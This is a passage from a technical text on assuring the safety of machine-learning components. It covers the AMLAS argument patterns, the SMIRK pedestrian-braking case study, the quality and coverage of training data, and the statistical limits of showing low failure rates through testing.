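Paterson and colleagues changed this last stage in the 2025 version, which has 18 activities and 36 documents. Engineers now record their assumptions about the deployed system, check the hardware and software against those assumptions, and then test the integration. If the car's computer requires a compressed version of the model that stores its weights less precisely, the engineers must rerun the verification on that computer, because compression can degrade the model. The 2025 pattern also adds a claim that the test data are sufficient to verify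 the intent of each requirement. However, it has no separate claim that the system tolerates the model's predicted errors, and leaves recovery from them to the design of the wider system. A developer using the new pattern for a pedestrian detector would do well to keep the old claim too.

### The assembled argument

Put together and shortened, the 2021 patterns make this argument. The names in brackets are the evidence.

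- Goal G1.1: The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
  - Context: descriptions of the environment, the system and the component; the list of allocated requirements.
  - Assumption A1.1: The system safety process has correctly identified those requirements.
  - Strategy S1.1: argue over development and deployment.
    - Goal G2.1: The model, as developed, satisfies the allocated requirements.
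      - Goal G2.3: The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones. (Validation results)
      - Goal G2.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements.
        - Assurance claim point for data, Goal G3.1: The data are sufficient.
          - Goal G3.2: The data requirements make an adequate model possible. (Justification report)
          - Goal G3.3: The data meet those requirements. (Data validation results)
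        - Assurance claim point for learning, Goal G4.1: The development of the model is sufficient.
          - Goal G4.2: The model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data. (Internal test results)
          - Goal G4.3: The development approach is sufficient. (Development log)
        - Goals G2.4 and G2.5: The model satisfies its performance and its robustness requirements.
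          - Goal G5.1, repeated for each requirement: The model satisfies this requirement.
            - Goal G5.2: Verification was independent of development. (Verification log)
            - At least one of:
              - Goal G5.3: The model satisfies the requirement on the verification data. (Test results)
              - Goal G5.4: Formal verification shows that the model has the specified properties. (Proof results)
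    - Goal G6.1: The component still satisfies its allocated requirements after deployment.
      - Goal G6.2: It does so in the operational scenarios. (Integration test results)
      - Goal G6.3: It continues to do so in operation.
        - Goal G6.6: The system detects the component's predicted errors and responds acceptably.
        - Goal G6.7: The behaviour observed in operation still satisfies the requirements. (No support yet)

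The argument depends heavily on assumption A1.1. If the car's engineers specified 50 metres when the car needs 80 to stop, every claim lower in the argument could be true and the car would still be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues leave the defence of A1.1 to the safety case for the whole system, which SACE covers. They also leave some claims for the developer to support, including G6.7 and the claim that the test platform resembles the one in service.

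The method is also limited mainly to offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the component enters service. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the parts on requirements and data may also help with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and a later adaptation called AMLAS-RL addresses controllers trained this way. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models such as chatbots. A developer who uses a language model to plan a robot's actions therefore cannot assume that the patterns fit.

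### SMIRK, a complete case by outsiders

The fullest independent test of AMLAS is a Swedish research project on SMIRK, a system that automatically brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the safety case for SMIRK's learned part in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and released the code and data. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers, although they invited the developers to give a workshop. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its makers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

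They kept the operational design domain very small. The car travels at no more than 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The driver remains responsible for driving.

SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a small neural network (YOLOv5s, with about 7.5 million parameters) looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the object resembles the training data. This detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. Simple rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If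 the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

The project's hazard analysis found two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, which is very severe, but an attentive driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which is less severe, but the driver can do almost nothing about it. This partly explains why the requirements allow far fewer false alarms than misses. A driverless car could not reuse these limits, since it has no driver to brake after a miss.

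Borg and colleagues adapted most of the performance requirements from earlier research on pedestrian detection at crossings. They took the required accuracy of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and say that feasibility studies and system tests validated it for SMIRK. This validation shows that the figure is achievable and that the simulated car works with it, but not how much risk remains at that accuracy, which Stage 2 is supposed to establish.

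The data came from 4,928 simulated scenes with a pedestrian and 100 with a geometric shape, such as a cone, that the car should not brake for. The project divided its eight human figures among the three data sets, with no figure in more than one. The network trained on three adults, and the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. One company led model development and another led verification.

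The verification results below are from 2022 and are no guide to what newer detectors can do.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
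| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone failed the false-positive requirement. The out-of-distribution detector fixed this by rejecting every geometric shape. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and the system could process images about twice as fast as required even in the slowest case. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

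The last row of the table contradicts that conclusion. The requirement allows more than one miss in only 1% of five-frame sequences, but they compare the measured rate with a limit of 3%. The complete component's rate of 2.3% is within that limit but does not meet the requirement. They should have explained the change in the safety case or recorded a failure.

The out-of-distribution detector also reduced one hazard but increased the other. Within 80 metres it cut false positives from 330 to 23, but the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972. Across all distances it caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker, the only adult man in the verification data. SMIRK must both find every pedestrian and reject objects unlike its training data, and these requirements conflict when a pedestrian looks unlike anyone in that data. Once SMIRK has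 rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later frames, so one mistake can make it ignore a real person for the rest of the car's approach.

This problem was barely visible in the internal test data, where misses within 80 metres rose only from 173 to 193. The verification team found it by testing figures that the developers had not used, which is good evidence for AMLAS's requirement of a separate verification set.

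The complete component also missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image in the verification data. A strict assessor could count this as another failure, because one robustness requirement is that the component perform as required in every situation within the design domain.

The project then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen so that every pair of conditions, such as a running pedestrian and a fast car, appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit them at 15.99. Both counted as passes because the test only required the system to start braking, so the learned component can pass in a scenario where the car hits someone at almost full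 speed. Braking at 8 m/s² from 20 metres away would have slowed the car to about 3 metres per second before impact. SMIRK sent its signal as soon as the radar reported the danger, so the delay was probably in the simulated radar or brakes.

None of the four scenarios with the road worker ended in a collision, but this is only weak reassurance. The complete component missed him in about 4% of the images of him, and four scenarios are too few to show how often such misses would lead to a collision. In the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, the car never braked.

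Borg and colleagues judged that AMLAS worked well with ISO 21448, a car industry standard on hazards caused by inadequate design in a system that works as designed. The standard helped them consider the whole system, and AMLAS helped them organise the evidence about the learned component. They could also apply both after some early prototyping. But both gave only high-level guidance, and even this tiny operating domain led to a large safety case. The team spent a lot of time agreeing on what the metrics meant. For example, a box that covers only part of a pedestrian can count as a false positive, even though braking for that person would be correct. They also found no good way to specify which objects other than pedestrians a simulated data set should contain.

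The industrial partners also did not want their names attached to anything that might imply liability, so the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That was understandable for a research demonstrator, but it would be a serious defect in a real safety case, because an assessor needs to know who did the work and who checked it.

### Wildfires, sepsis and the NHS

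Paterson and colleagues briefly describe several other applications. Hawkins, who also led the AMLAS guidance, and colleagues applied the full method to a satellite system that raises wildfire alerts. The argument focused on two hazards, missed fires and false alerts, and covered how they were controlled at every stage. This shows that the method can be completed outside the car industry, but the people who applied it already knew it very well.

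Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the "AI Clinician", a system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive care patients with sepsis. The system uses reinforcement learning, which is outside AMLAS's main focus. Stages 1 and 2 were the hardest because the patient's condition and the hospital setting are both very uncertain, whereas engineers know the correct response to a stop sign. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's recommendations could lead to them.

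A hazard that nobody had identified during design emerged after deployment in a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map it showed to the doctor. The developers had to revisit the hazard analysis that AMLAS takes as input.

England's National Health Service also examined the method in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022), which reports on three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One made a system that reads mammograms alongside a radiologist, and the other made one that identifies patients likely to need unplanned hospital care. Both accepted starting from the safety of the whole system, and both already produced much of the material that AMLAS requires. But neither explicitly derived its model's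 requirements from the system's requirements. They mostly judged safety by performance scores, and the mammogram system's manufacturer said it was "difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety".

The second manufacturer's targets show why that is risky. The manufacturer wanted the model to miss no patients in extreme cases such as deaths, and to have an area under the curve above 0.80. The area under the curve is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who will need care above one who won't. It doesn't measure how many of the patients who die the model would miss at the hospital's threshold.

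The review also noted that hospital data may underrepresent people who rarely attend, and that it was unclear which of AMLAS's four data properties should cover changes in the patient population over time. The second manufacturer warned that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their main job. Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was clearly useful for healthcare but needed supplementary guidance, which the NHS has since published. Their evidence is limited because they interviewed only two manufacturers, neither of which built a safety case with the method for the review, and one of the review's authors had helped develop AMLAS.

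### Open questions

Paterson and colleagues list three questions that they have not yet answered:

- how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements;
- how to justify the required properties of the data on safety grounds;
- how to monitor a component so that its requirements and verification evidence remain valid throughout its life.

SMIRK is relevant to the first two. Its developers took their accuracy figure from an example in the guidance instead of deriving it from an acceptable level of risk. Their data requirements included every type of pedestrian in the operating domain, including male road workers, but they put each human figure in only one data set, so the training data contained no road workers. The method's developers also want to extend it to reinforcement learning and other types of learning, and to apply it to larger systems in real use.

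It is also unknown whether AMLAS leads to safer components than another method would. Paterson and colleagues report no controlled comparison. They cite AMLAS's influence on guidance for defence, healthcare and cars, and are running further case studies to examine whether it is feasible and produces a clear safety case. Case studies can show that teams are able to follow the method, but not whether they would have found the same faults with a simple checklist or their industry's ordinary practice.

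A useful experiment would give several teams the same component with known faults in its data, requirements and tests. Some teams would use AMLAS and others a different method, and independent assessors would count how many of the faults each safety case revealed. SMIRK would be a good starting point because its code, data and argument are public.

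## Training and test data as evidence

Because a learned component's data stand in for a detailed specification, a safety case has to support the claims that the data requirements call for the right examples and that the data meet those requirements. SMIRK's training set did not meet its data requirements because it lacked the road workers they included.

### The four properties

Under AMLAS, developers write data requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The requirements in this table come from Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, and the failures are illustrations.

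| Property | Meaning | Stop-sign requirement | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the system and the place where it will operate | Images resemble those from the car's own camera, and show only signs found on UK roads | The detector learns foreign signs and a camera angle that the car never has |
| Completeness | The data cover the listed ranges of conditions | Images represent every viable combination of the six listed features | The detector misses signs in heavy rain because every training image was dry |
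| Accuracy | Labels and measurements are correct within stated limits | Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | The car places a half-hidden sign too far away because labellers boxed only the visible half |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of images | The detector learns the common speed signs well and the rare stop signs badly |

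Developers can meet such requirements without getting much safer data. In the worked example, the photographs come from Germany, so the team removes the signs that British roads don't have, but this doesn't supply the British signs missing from German roads. The team also has too few pictures of certain wildlife warning signs, so it merges those classes into one to restore the balance. The merger is probably harmless there, but the same reasoning would let a developer merge stop signs with give-way signs. An assessor should check the data generation log for such changes.

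Data that is balanced by class can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, 93.6% of whose training data came from male patients, although hospitals would use it for women too.

### Covering the operating conditions

The stop-sign example's 1,728 combinations come from six features: rain, fog and glare at four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage at three. The completeness requirement covers only "viable" combinations, so developers can drop impossible ones. If "dark" means night, for example, sun glare cannot occur, which removes 432 combinations and leaves 1,296. The number of combinations grows quickly with more features or finer levels. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obscuration, which makes 16,856.

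Pairwise coverage is a less demanding target that requires every pair of levels from two different features to appear in at least one test case. The stop-sign features have 183 such pairs, and each case contains 15 of them. Rain and fog alone make 16 pairs, and a case can contain only one of those, so at least 16 cases are necessary. About 20 well-chosen cases are enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) anticipates pairwise coverage for learned components, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

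Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the detector fails only when a sign is half hidden in high fog and darkness. Three test cases could cover every pair of these conditions: high fog and darkness with a clear view of the sign, high fog and a half-hidden sign in bright light, and a half-hidden sign in the dark without fog. The detector would pass all three. Fog, ambient light and obscuration have 36 three-way combinations, so a set of 20 cases must leave out at least 16. Paterson and colleagues address this by asking experts which combinations have caused problems for human drivers or earlier autonomous systems and adding those to the verification data, which works for combinations already known to be difficult.

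Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tried to cover every combination in a smaller problem. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Its inputs are the height difference, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into ranges gave 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice.

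They then removed cells that they judged could not lead to a collision. The pilot's aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, and a near miss means passing within 100 feet, so with 10 seconds left, only height differences below about 633 feet matter. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart. Their existing 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 2,001 of the 76,416 remaining cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that a large data set can still leave most of the relevant cells empty.

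The reduction needs its own argument in a safety case. Stefani and colleagues say they discard a combination only if it is provably infeasible or non-critical, but their largest cut, fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed, does not meet that standard. They fixed it because the other aircraft flew level in their scenarios, but real aircraft climb and descend. Removing the encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart also assumes that the network gives sensible advice in them. Advice to climb could endanger a pilot who is below the other aircraft and descending, and no test in the reduced set would reveal that error.

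### Getting the proportions right

A test set can include every condition and still give a misleading error rate. Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in clear weather and 10% in fog, and 2% of the signs it passes are in fog. On the road it misses 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%. On a test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy images, it would miss 5.5%. The verification data in AMLAS deliberately overrepresent difficult cases, so the overall score on them does not estimate the error rate in service. Developers should report an error rate for each condition and weight the rates by how often the conditions occur.

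For this reason EASA asks for representativeness as well as completeness, meaning that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. Stefani and colleagues examine three ways to measure it, one operating parameter at a time. The chi-squared test compares the observed share qᵢ of the data in each range with the target share pᵢ, and for n samples its statistic is

χ² = n Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

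Because the statistic grows with n, a large enough data set fails over a trivial mismatch. For two equally likely ranges, a 51–49 split gives 0.4 with 1,000 samples and 40 with 100,000, and the usual limit is 3.84. They therefore prefer measures that do not grow in this way, among them the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This measure is zero when the data match the target exactly. They suggest treating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that these are not regulatory limits. When a range contains no data, they set its share to one in a million to keep the sum finite.

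Leaving out a rare condition hardly affects the measure, however dangerous the condition is. Suppose fog should make up 0.4% of the data, but the data set contains none. The divergence is 0.004 × log(4,000) + 0.996 × log(0.996), or about 0.03, which counts as excellent. The completeness check that comes next in their process would find the gap, provided that fog has a range of its own.

### Keeping the data sets apart

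Developers choose the model that scores best on the internal test data, so its score tends to overstate its performance. Suppose they train 100 candidates, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and test each on 1,000 signs. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best will miss only about 3.3% by chance, and the developers will choose it. Its true miss rate is still 5%, which is why a separate team tests the chosen model on verification data that played no part in the choice.

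The verification data can lose this value too. Each time verification fails and developers return to an earlier stage, they learn something about the verification data, and after several rounds they are in effect using it to choose models. Hiding the images from them, as AMLAS requires, does not prevent this, because they still learn from the test results. Developers who have been through several rounds should collect new data for the final round.

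Leakage occurs when a model receives information in training that it would not have in use. It often happens when developers divide data into training and test sets. If they assign video frames at random, nearly identical neighbouring frames will end up in both sets. Dividing by journey prevents that, but the same street can still appear in both sets because cars often drive down it on different days.

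*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the effect of overlap between training and test locations in two public driving data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. The models it tested map the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from current sensor data. In nuScenes, 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a place in the training data. In Argoverse 2 the figures were 45% and 42%. The study divided both data sets again so that training and test locations hardly overlapped, then retrained the models. The score of MapTRv2, the best camera-only model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on that data set and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

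With the original division, one model drew road edges that were completely hidden in its camera images, so it was probably recalling the street from training. The overlap also exaggerated the benefit of more training data. Training on four times as many nuScenes frames raised the score by up to 24.9 points with the original division and by at most 0.7 with the new one. A team relying on the original division would have concluded that more frames from the same streets were worth paying for.

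Whether the overlap counts as leakage depends on the operational design domain. The original division may be a fair test for a shuttle that will only drive the streets in its training data, but not for a car that is supposed to handle new streets. Stop signs, like road edges, stay in one place, so a detector could learn to recognise a junction instead of the sign. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating data by place, time and feature, and describes a method that searches the test set for images that closely resemble training images. This search finds near-copies, but might not match two pictures of a junction taken from opposite directions.

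### Wrong and missing labels

KITTI is a collection of street scenes that researchers have used since 2012 to train and compare detectors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators label it again, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Experts then searched 600 images for objects missing from either set of labels. The original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another set of street images. The new labels lacked 11.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

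The KITTI figure is so high partly because it counts objects in areas that the data set's makers had marked as "don't care". Penquitt and colleagues also counted only the missing objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and whose class the annotators largely agreed on. These came to 2.4% of KITTI's original labels. The stop-sign detector, however, has to find smaller objects than these. With the camera assumed earlier, a stop sign 0.75 metres tall fills 40 pixels at about 19 metres, and the car has to detect it at 80 metres.

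Two other checks of KITTI also found many label errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a manual correction of 97 images that added 430 boxes, changed 494 and removed 41. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) put the rate of missing and inaccurate pedestrian labels at 18% or more.

Missing labels can make a detector look safer than it is. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 stop signs, and labellers overlooked the 100 that are hardest to see. The detector misses 9 of the 900 labelled signs, so its measured miss rate is 1%. If it also misses 30 of the 100 unlabelled signs, its true miss rate is 3.9%. The 70 unlabelled signs it finds count as false alarms.

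The usual remedy is to recheck every image where the detector and the labels disagree. Here that would turn the 70 false alarms into correct detections, and the measured miss rate would fall to 9 in 970, or 0.9%. But the 30 signs that both the labellers and the detector missed would remain unnoticed, because the detector and the labels agree on them. To find them, developers need people to relabel a sample without seeing the detector's output. They also need good labellers, since *From Label Error Detection to Correction* warns that poor ones may introduce more errors than they fix.

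Training on the same labels makes this worse, because a detector can learn to ignore what the labellers ignored. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues think the detectors tuned to KITTI had become biased towards its original labels. Some of RT-DETR's fall must come from the different rules for "don't care" areas, so it doesn't measure label error alone, but it does show that a high score can depend on training and test labels having the same gaps.

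### Whether coverage scores predict failures

In the VerticalCAS method, a cell counts as covered once a single test falls inside it, whatever the network did in that test. Stefani and colleagues accept that this shows only that someone tested that cell. They add that covering the inputs does not ensure coverage of the network's internal features, where two quite different inputs may produce almost the same response.

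Other researchers therefore measure coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) likens it to the share of a program's statements that its tests execute. *ADEPT* (Burnham, 2026) lists several alternatives and offers one tool to run them, because existing implementations are fragmented. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's response to an input differs from its responses to the training data. Mutation score is the share of deliberately altered models that the tests can distinguish from the original.

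Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates, is a weak analogue of code coverage. Programmers write each statement for a purpose, so a statement that no test has executed is an unchecked part of the design. A neuron has no requirement attached to it, and photographs of furniture might activate most of a stop-sign detector's neurons without testing it on a single sign. A high coverage score is useful in a safety case only if there is evidence that test sets with higher scores reveal more of the failures that happen in use.

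SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector rejected many images of the road worker in which the pedestrian detector had correctly found him, so unfamiliarity did not predict failure in those images. A developer with a fleet in service could test a coverage measure by checking whether an earlier model's recorded failures occurred in poorly covered conditions more often than ordinary driving did. Stefani and colleagues did not examine whether their network made more errors in the uncovered cells, which would have been a useful first step.

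### Wording the claim

Data evidence can support the claim that the known conditions are represented, but it cannot establish that the list of conditions includes everything important, because every coverage figure is measured against that list. Comparing the list with field data, as SACE recommends, can still expose some omissions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by De Gelder and colleagues: the share of the operational design domain that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of the driving data that the scenario catalogue covers. If 2% of recorded driving fits no category in the catalogue, the catalogue is incomplete, and developers can examine that 2% to find what is missing. But even a figure of 100% could mean that the categories are too broad, or that the recorded driving does not include a rare condition such as a flash flood.

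In a stop-sign safety case, the completeness goal could be "The verification data contain every pair of levels of the six listed features". The feature list would be a context, with an assurance claim point where expert review and driving records are used to argue that the list is adequate. An assessor can check the completeness goal by counting pairs. The goal "The data cover all conditions the car will meet" would need evidence about roads and weather that nobody has recorded.

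## Test results and operating records as evidence

Good test coverage shows that engineers tried a component in the listed conditions. A safety case also needs a claim about how rarely the component fails, and the strength of that claim depends on the number of independent tests and how closely they resembled real use.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a component fails on a proportion p of its inputs, and each test input is an independent draw from the inputs it will meet in service. The probability that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

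(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit on p is about 3/n. With 1,000 clean tests, the exact limit is 0.299% and the approximation gives 0.3%.

A 95% confidence level means that a component worse than the limit would pass the test without a failure less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular component meets the limit also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

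To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, a team needs to test it on about 30,000 independent images of pedestrians without a miss. If the detector misses one, the team needs about 47,000 images, and if it misses five, about 105,000.

### Frames and routes

The invented budget for the stop-sign detector allowed the car to miss one sign in 200, or 0.5%. Showing that the detector meets this budget takes about 600 approaches to signs without a miss. A team that counts frames instead could reach 600 after 12 approaches of 50 frames each. But if a sign missed in one frame is missed in every frame of that approach, the team has only 12 independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 22%.

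Statisticians often handle partial dependence with an effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per approach, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same approach. With ρ = 0.5, the 600 frames are worth about 24 independent ones, and the limit is about 12%. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no misses, because there is no way to see whether misses cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly argues that, for software in general, some doubt about independence is often warranted, and an assessor may have to allow for possible correlation in a long run of successes. Counting approaches rather than frames is the cautious choice.

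Results from repeated routes may not be independent, so counting every approach to a sign can overstate the evidence. A car that passes the same 60 signs on 100 days makes 6,000 approaches. If the detector misses none and the approaches are independent, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 0.05%. If a sign's position and surroundings decide whether the detector finds it, there are only 60 independent results and the limit is about 5%. The right limit is probably somewhere in between, since weather and light change from day to day. The repeats are much better evidence for a shuttle that will only ever pass those 60 signs.

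### The 275-million-mile calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same bound to road deaths. Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no worse than this, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

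The test is also hard to pass, because a car exactly as safe as the average driver would be expected to cause three deaths in that distance and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and a car with a tenth of that rate would have a 74% chance. If deaths do occur, the required distance grows. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human one would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so the distances a car must cover without one are shorter, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

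A hundred cars was more than any known fleet had in 2016. Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,900 cars. At the same speed and hours, they would drive 275 million miles in about four months. Taxis stop to charge and wait for passengers, so they would take longer, but driving that distance is now feasible. However, a fleet that large collects its miles by carrying the public, so the evidence arrives after the decision to let it carry passengers.

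### The limit on testing for very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates too low for any fleet to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, set out this problem in 1993. Civil aviation, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. By the 3/n bound, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 342 years.

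Bayesian statistics does not remove the difficulty of predicting reliability from a failure-free record. In this approach, an assessor starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate (the prior) and updates it with test results. Suppose the assessor initially treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible, then sees t hours without a failure. The updated density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives exactly one half. After ten years of operation without a failure, this assessor should therefore give only a 50% chance of another ten.

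Engineers of conventional systems can add other evidence to test results, such as proofs that the design is correct. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that machine learning rules out most established methods for gaining that assurance. The argument for a machine learning system therefore depends more on testing, even though testing is weakest for such systems.

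### Conservative Bayesian inference

Prior evidence can shorten the test, but in this setting the result is very sensitive to the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for the death rate of a new car. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence, after the test, that the rate is below the required bound p.

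With no failures, the worst prior places the favourable belief exactly at ε, the highest rate it allows. It places the rest only just above p, where an inadequate car has the best chance of a clean record. After n clean miles, the confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε a hundredth of p, and the prior confidence θ 90%. The odds that the car is good enough then start at 9 to 1. Driving 100 million miles without a death multiplies them by about 2.9, to 26 to 1, or 96% confidence. Confidence reaches 95% after about 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the classical distance. If θ is 50%, that takes about 273 million miles, so the prior barely shortens the distance.

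Zhao and colleagues also set a floor on the failure rate, for instance 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines can fail catastrophically however good the software is. If a single death occurs, the worst-case prior places the favourable belief at that floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts very heavily against the car. The developer in this example would then need nearly 1.6 billion miles to reach 95% confidence, compared with about 435 million under the classical bound. An assessor could reduce that mileage by justifying a more detailed prior, but would have to find evidence for it.

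Most of the argument therefore depends on θ. In the example, somebody has to be 90% sure, before any road testing, that the car will kill people one hundredth as often as human drivers do. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, on verification of simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, and on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound, though there are few earlier machine-learned driving systems to count. A safety case that uses the method needs an assurance claim point on θ, and an assessor should spend more time on it than on the mileage.

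*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a more modest use of the method by Bishop and colleagues. A developer deploys in stages, and at each stage claims only a probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. Safe operation then allows a tighter prediction for the next stage. This suits a fleet that must gather evidence on public roads, though the people there still bear the early risk.

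### What the log has to record

All these methods assume that somebody can tell from the records when the component failed. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. A log that gave only the total of four failures would not show how many were missed interventions, the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad found that even conservative use of such coarse records, for example by treating all four failures as missed interventions, can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

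Interventions also make the evidence incomplete. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the log does not show whether one would have happened without braking. Analysts have to reconstruct that from the data recorded before the intervention, usually by simulation, and the answer depends on how the simulation models other road users. The same is true when a safety driver takes over during a test drive. Developers sometimes plot the falling rate of these takeovers, but Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend does not justify a safety claim.

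### Weighting situations by how often they occur

Weighting error rates by condition, as with the detector in clear weather and fog, requires an operational profile, which states how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build a reliability assessment model for classifiers on this idea. They divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label, and calculate

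λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, estimated from the density of the collected data. λᵢ is the proportion of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong, estimated by drawing random points inside it. The sum of Opᵢλᵢ over all cells, λ, is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input.

Dong and colleagues' running example uses a simple classifier on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by the operational profile gave a higher rate, λ, of 0.49%, because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were common. However, the classifier got 1.80% of the ordinary test data wrong, almost four times λ. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile, and if that is true, the test error and λ estimate the same quantity.

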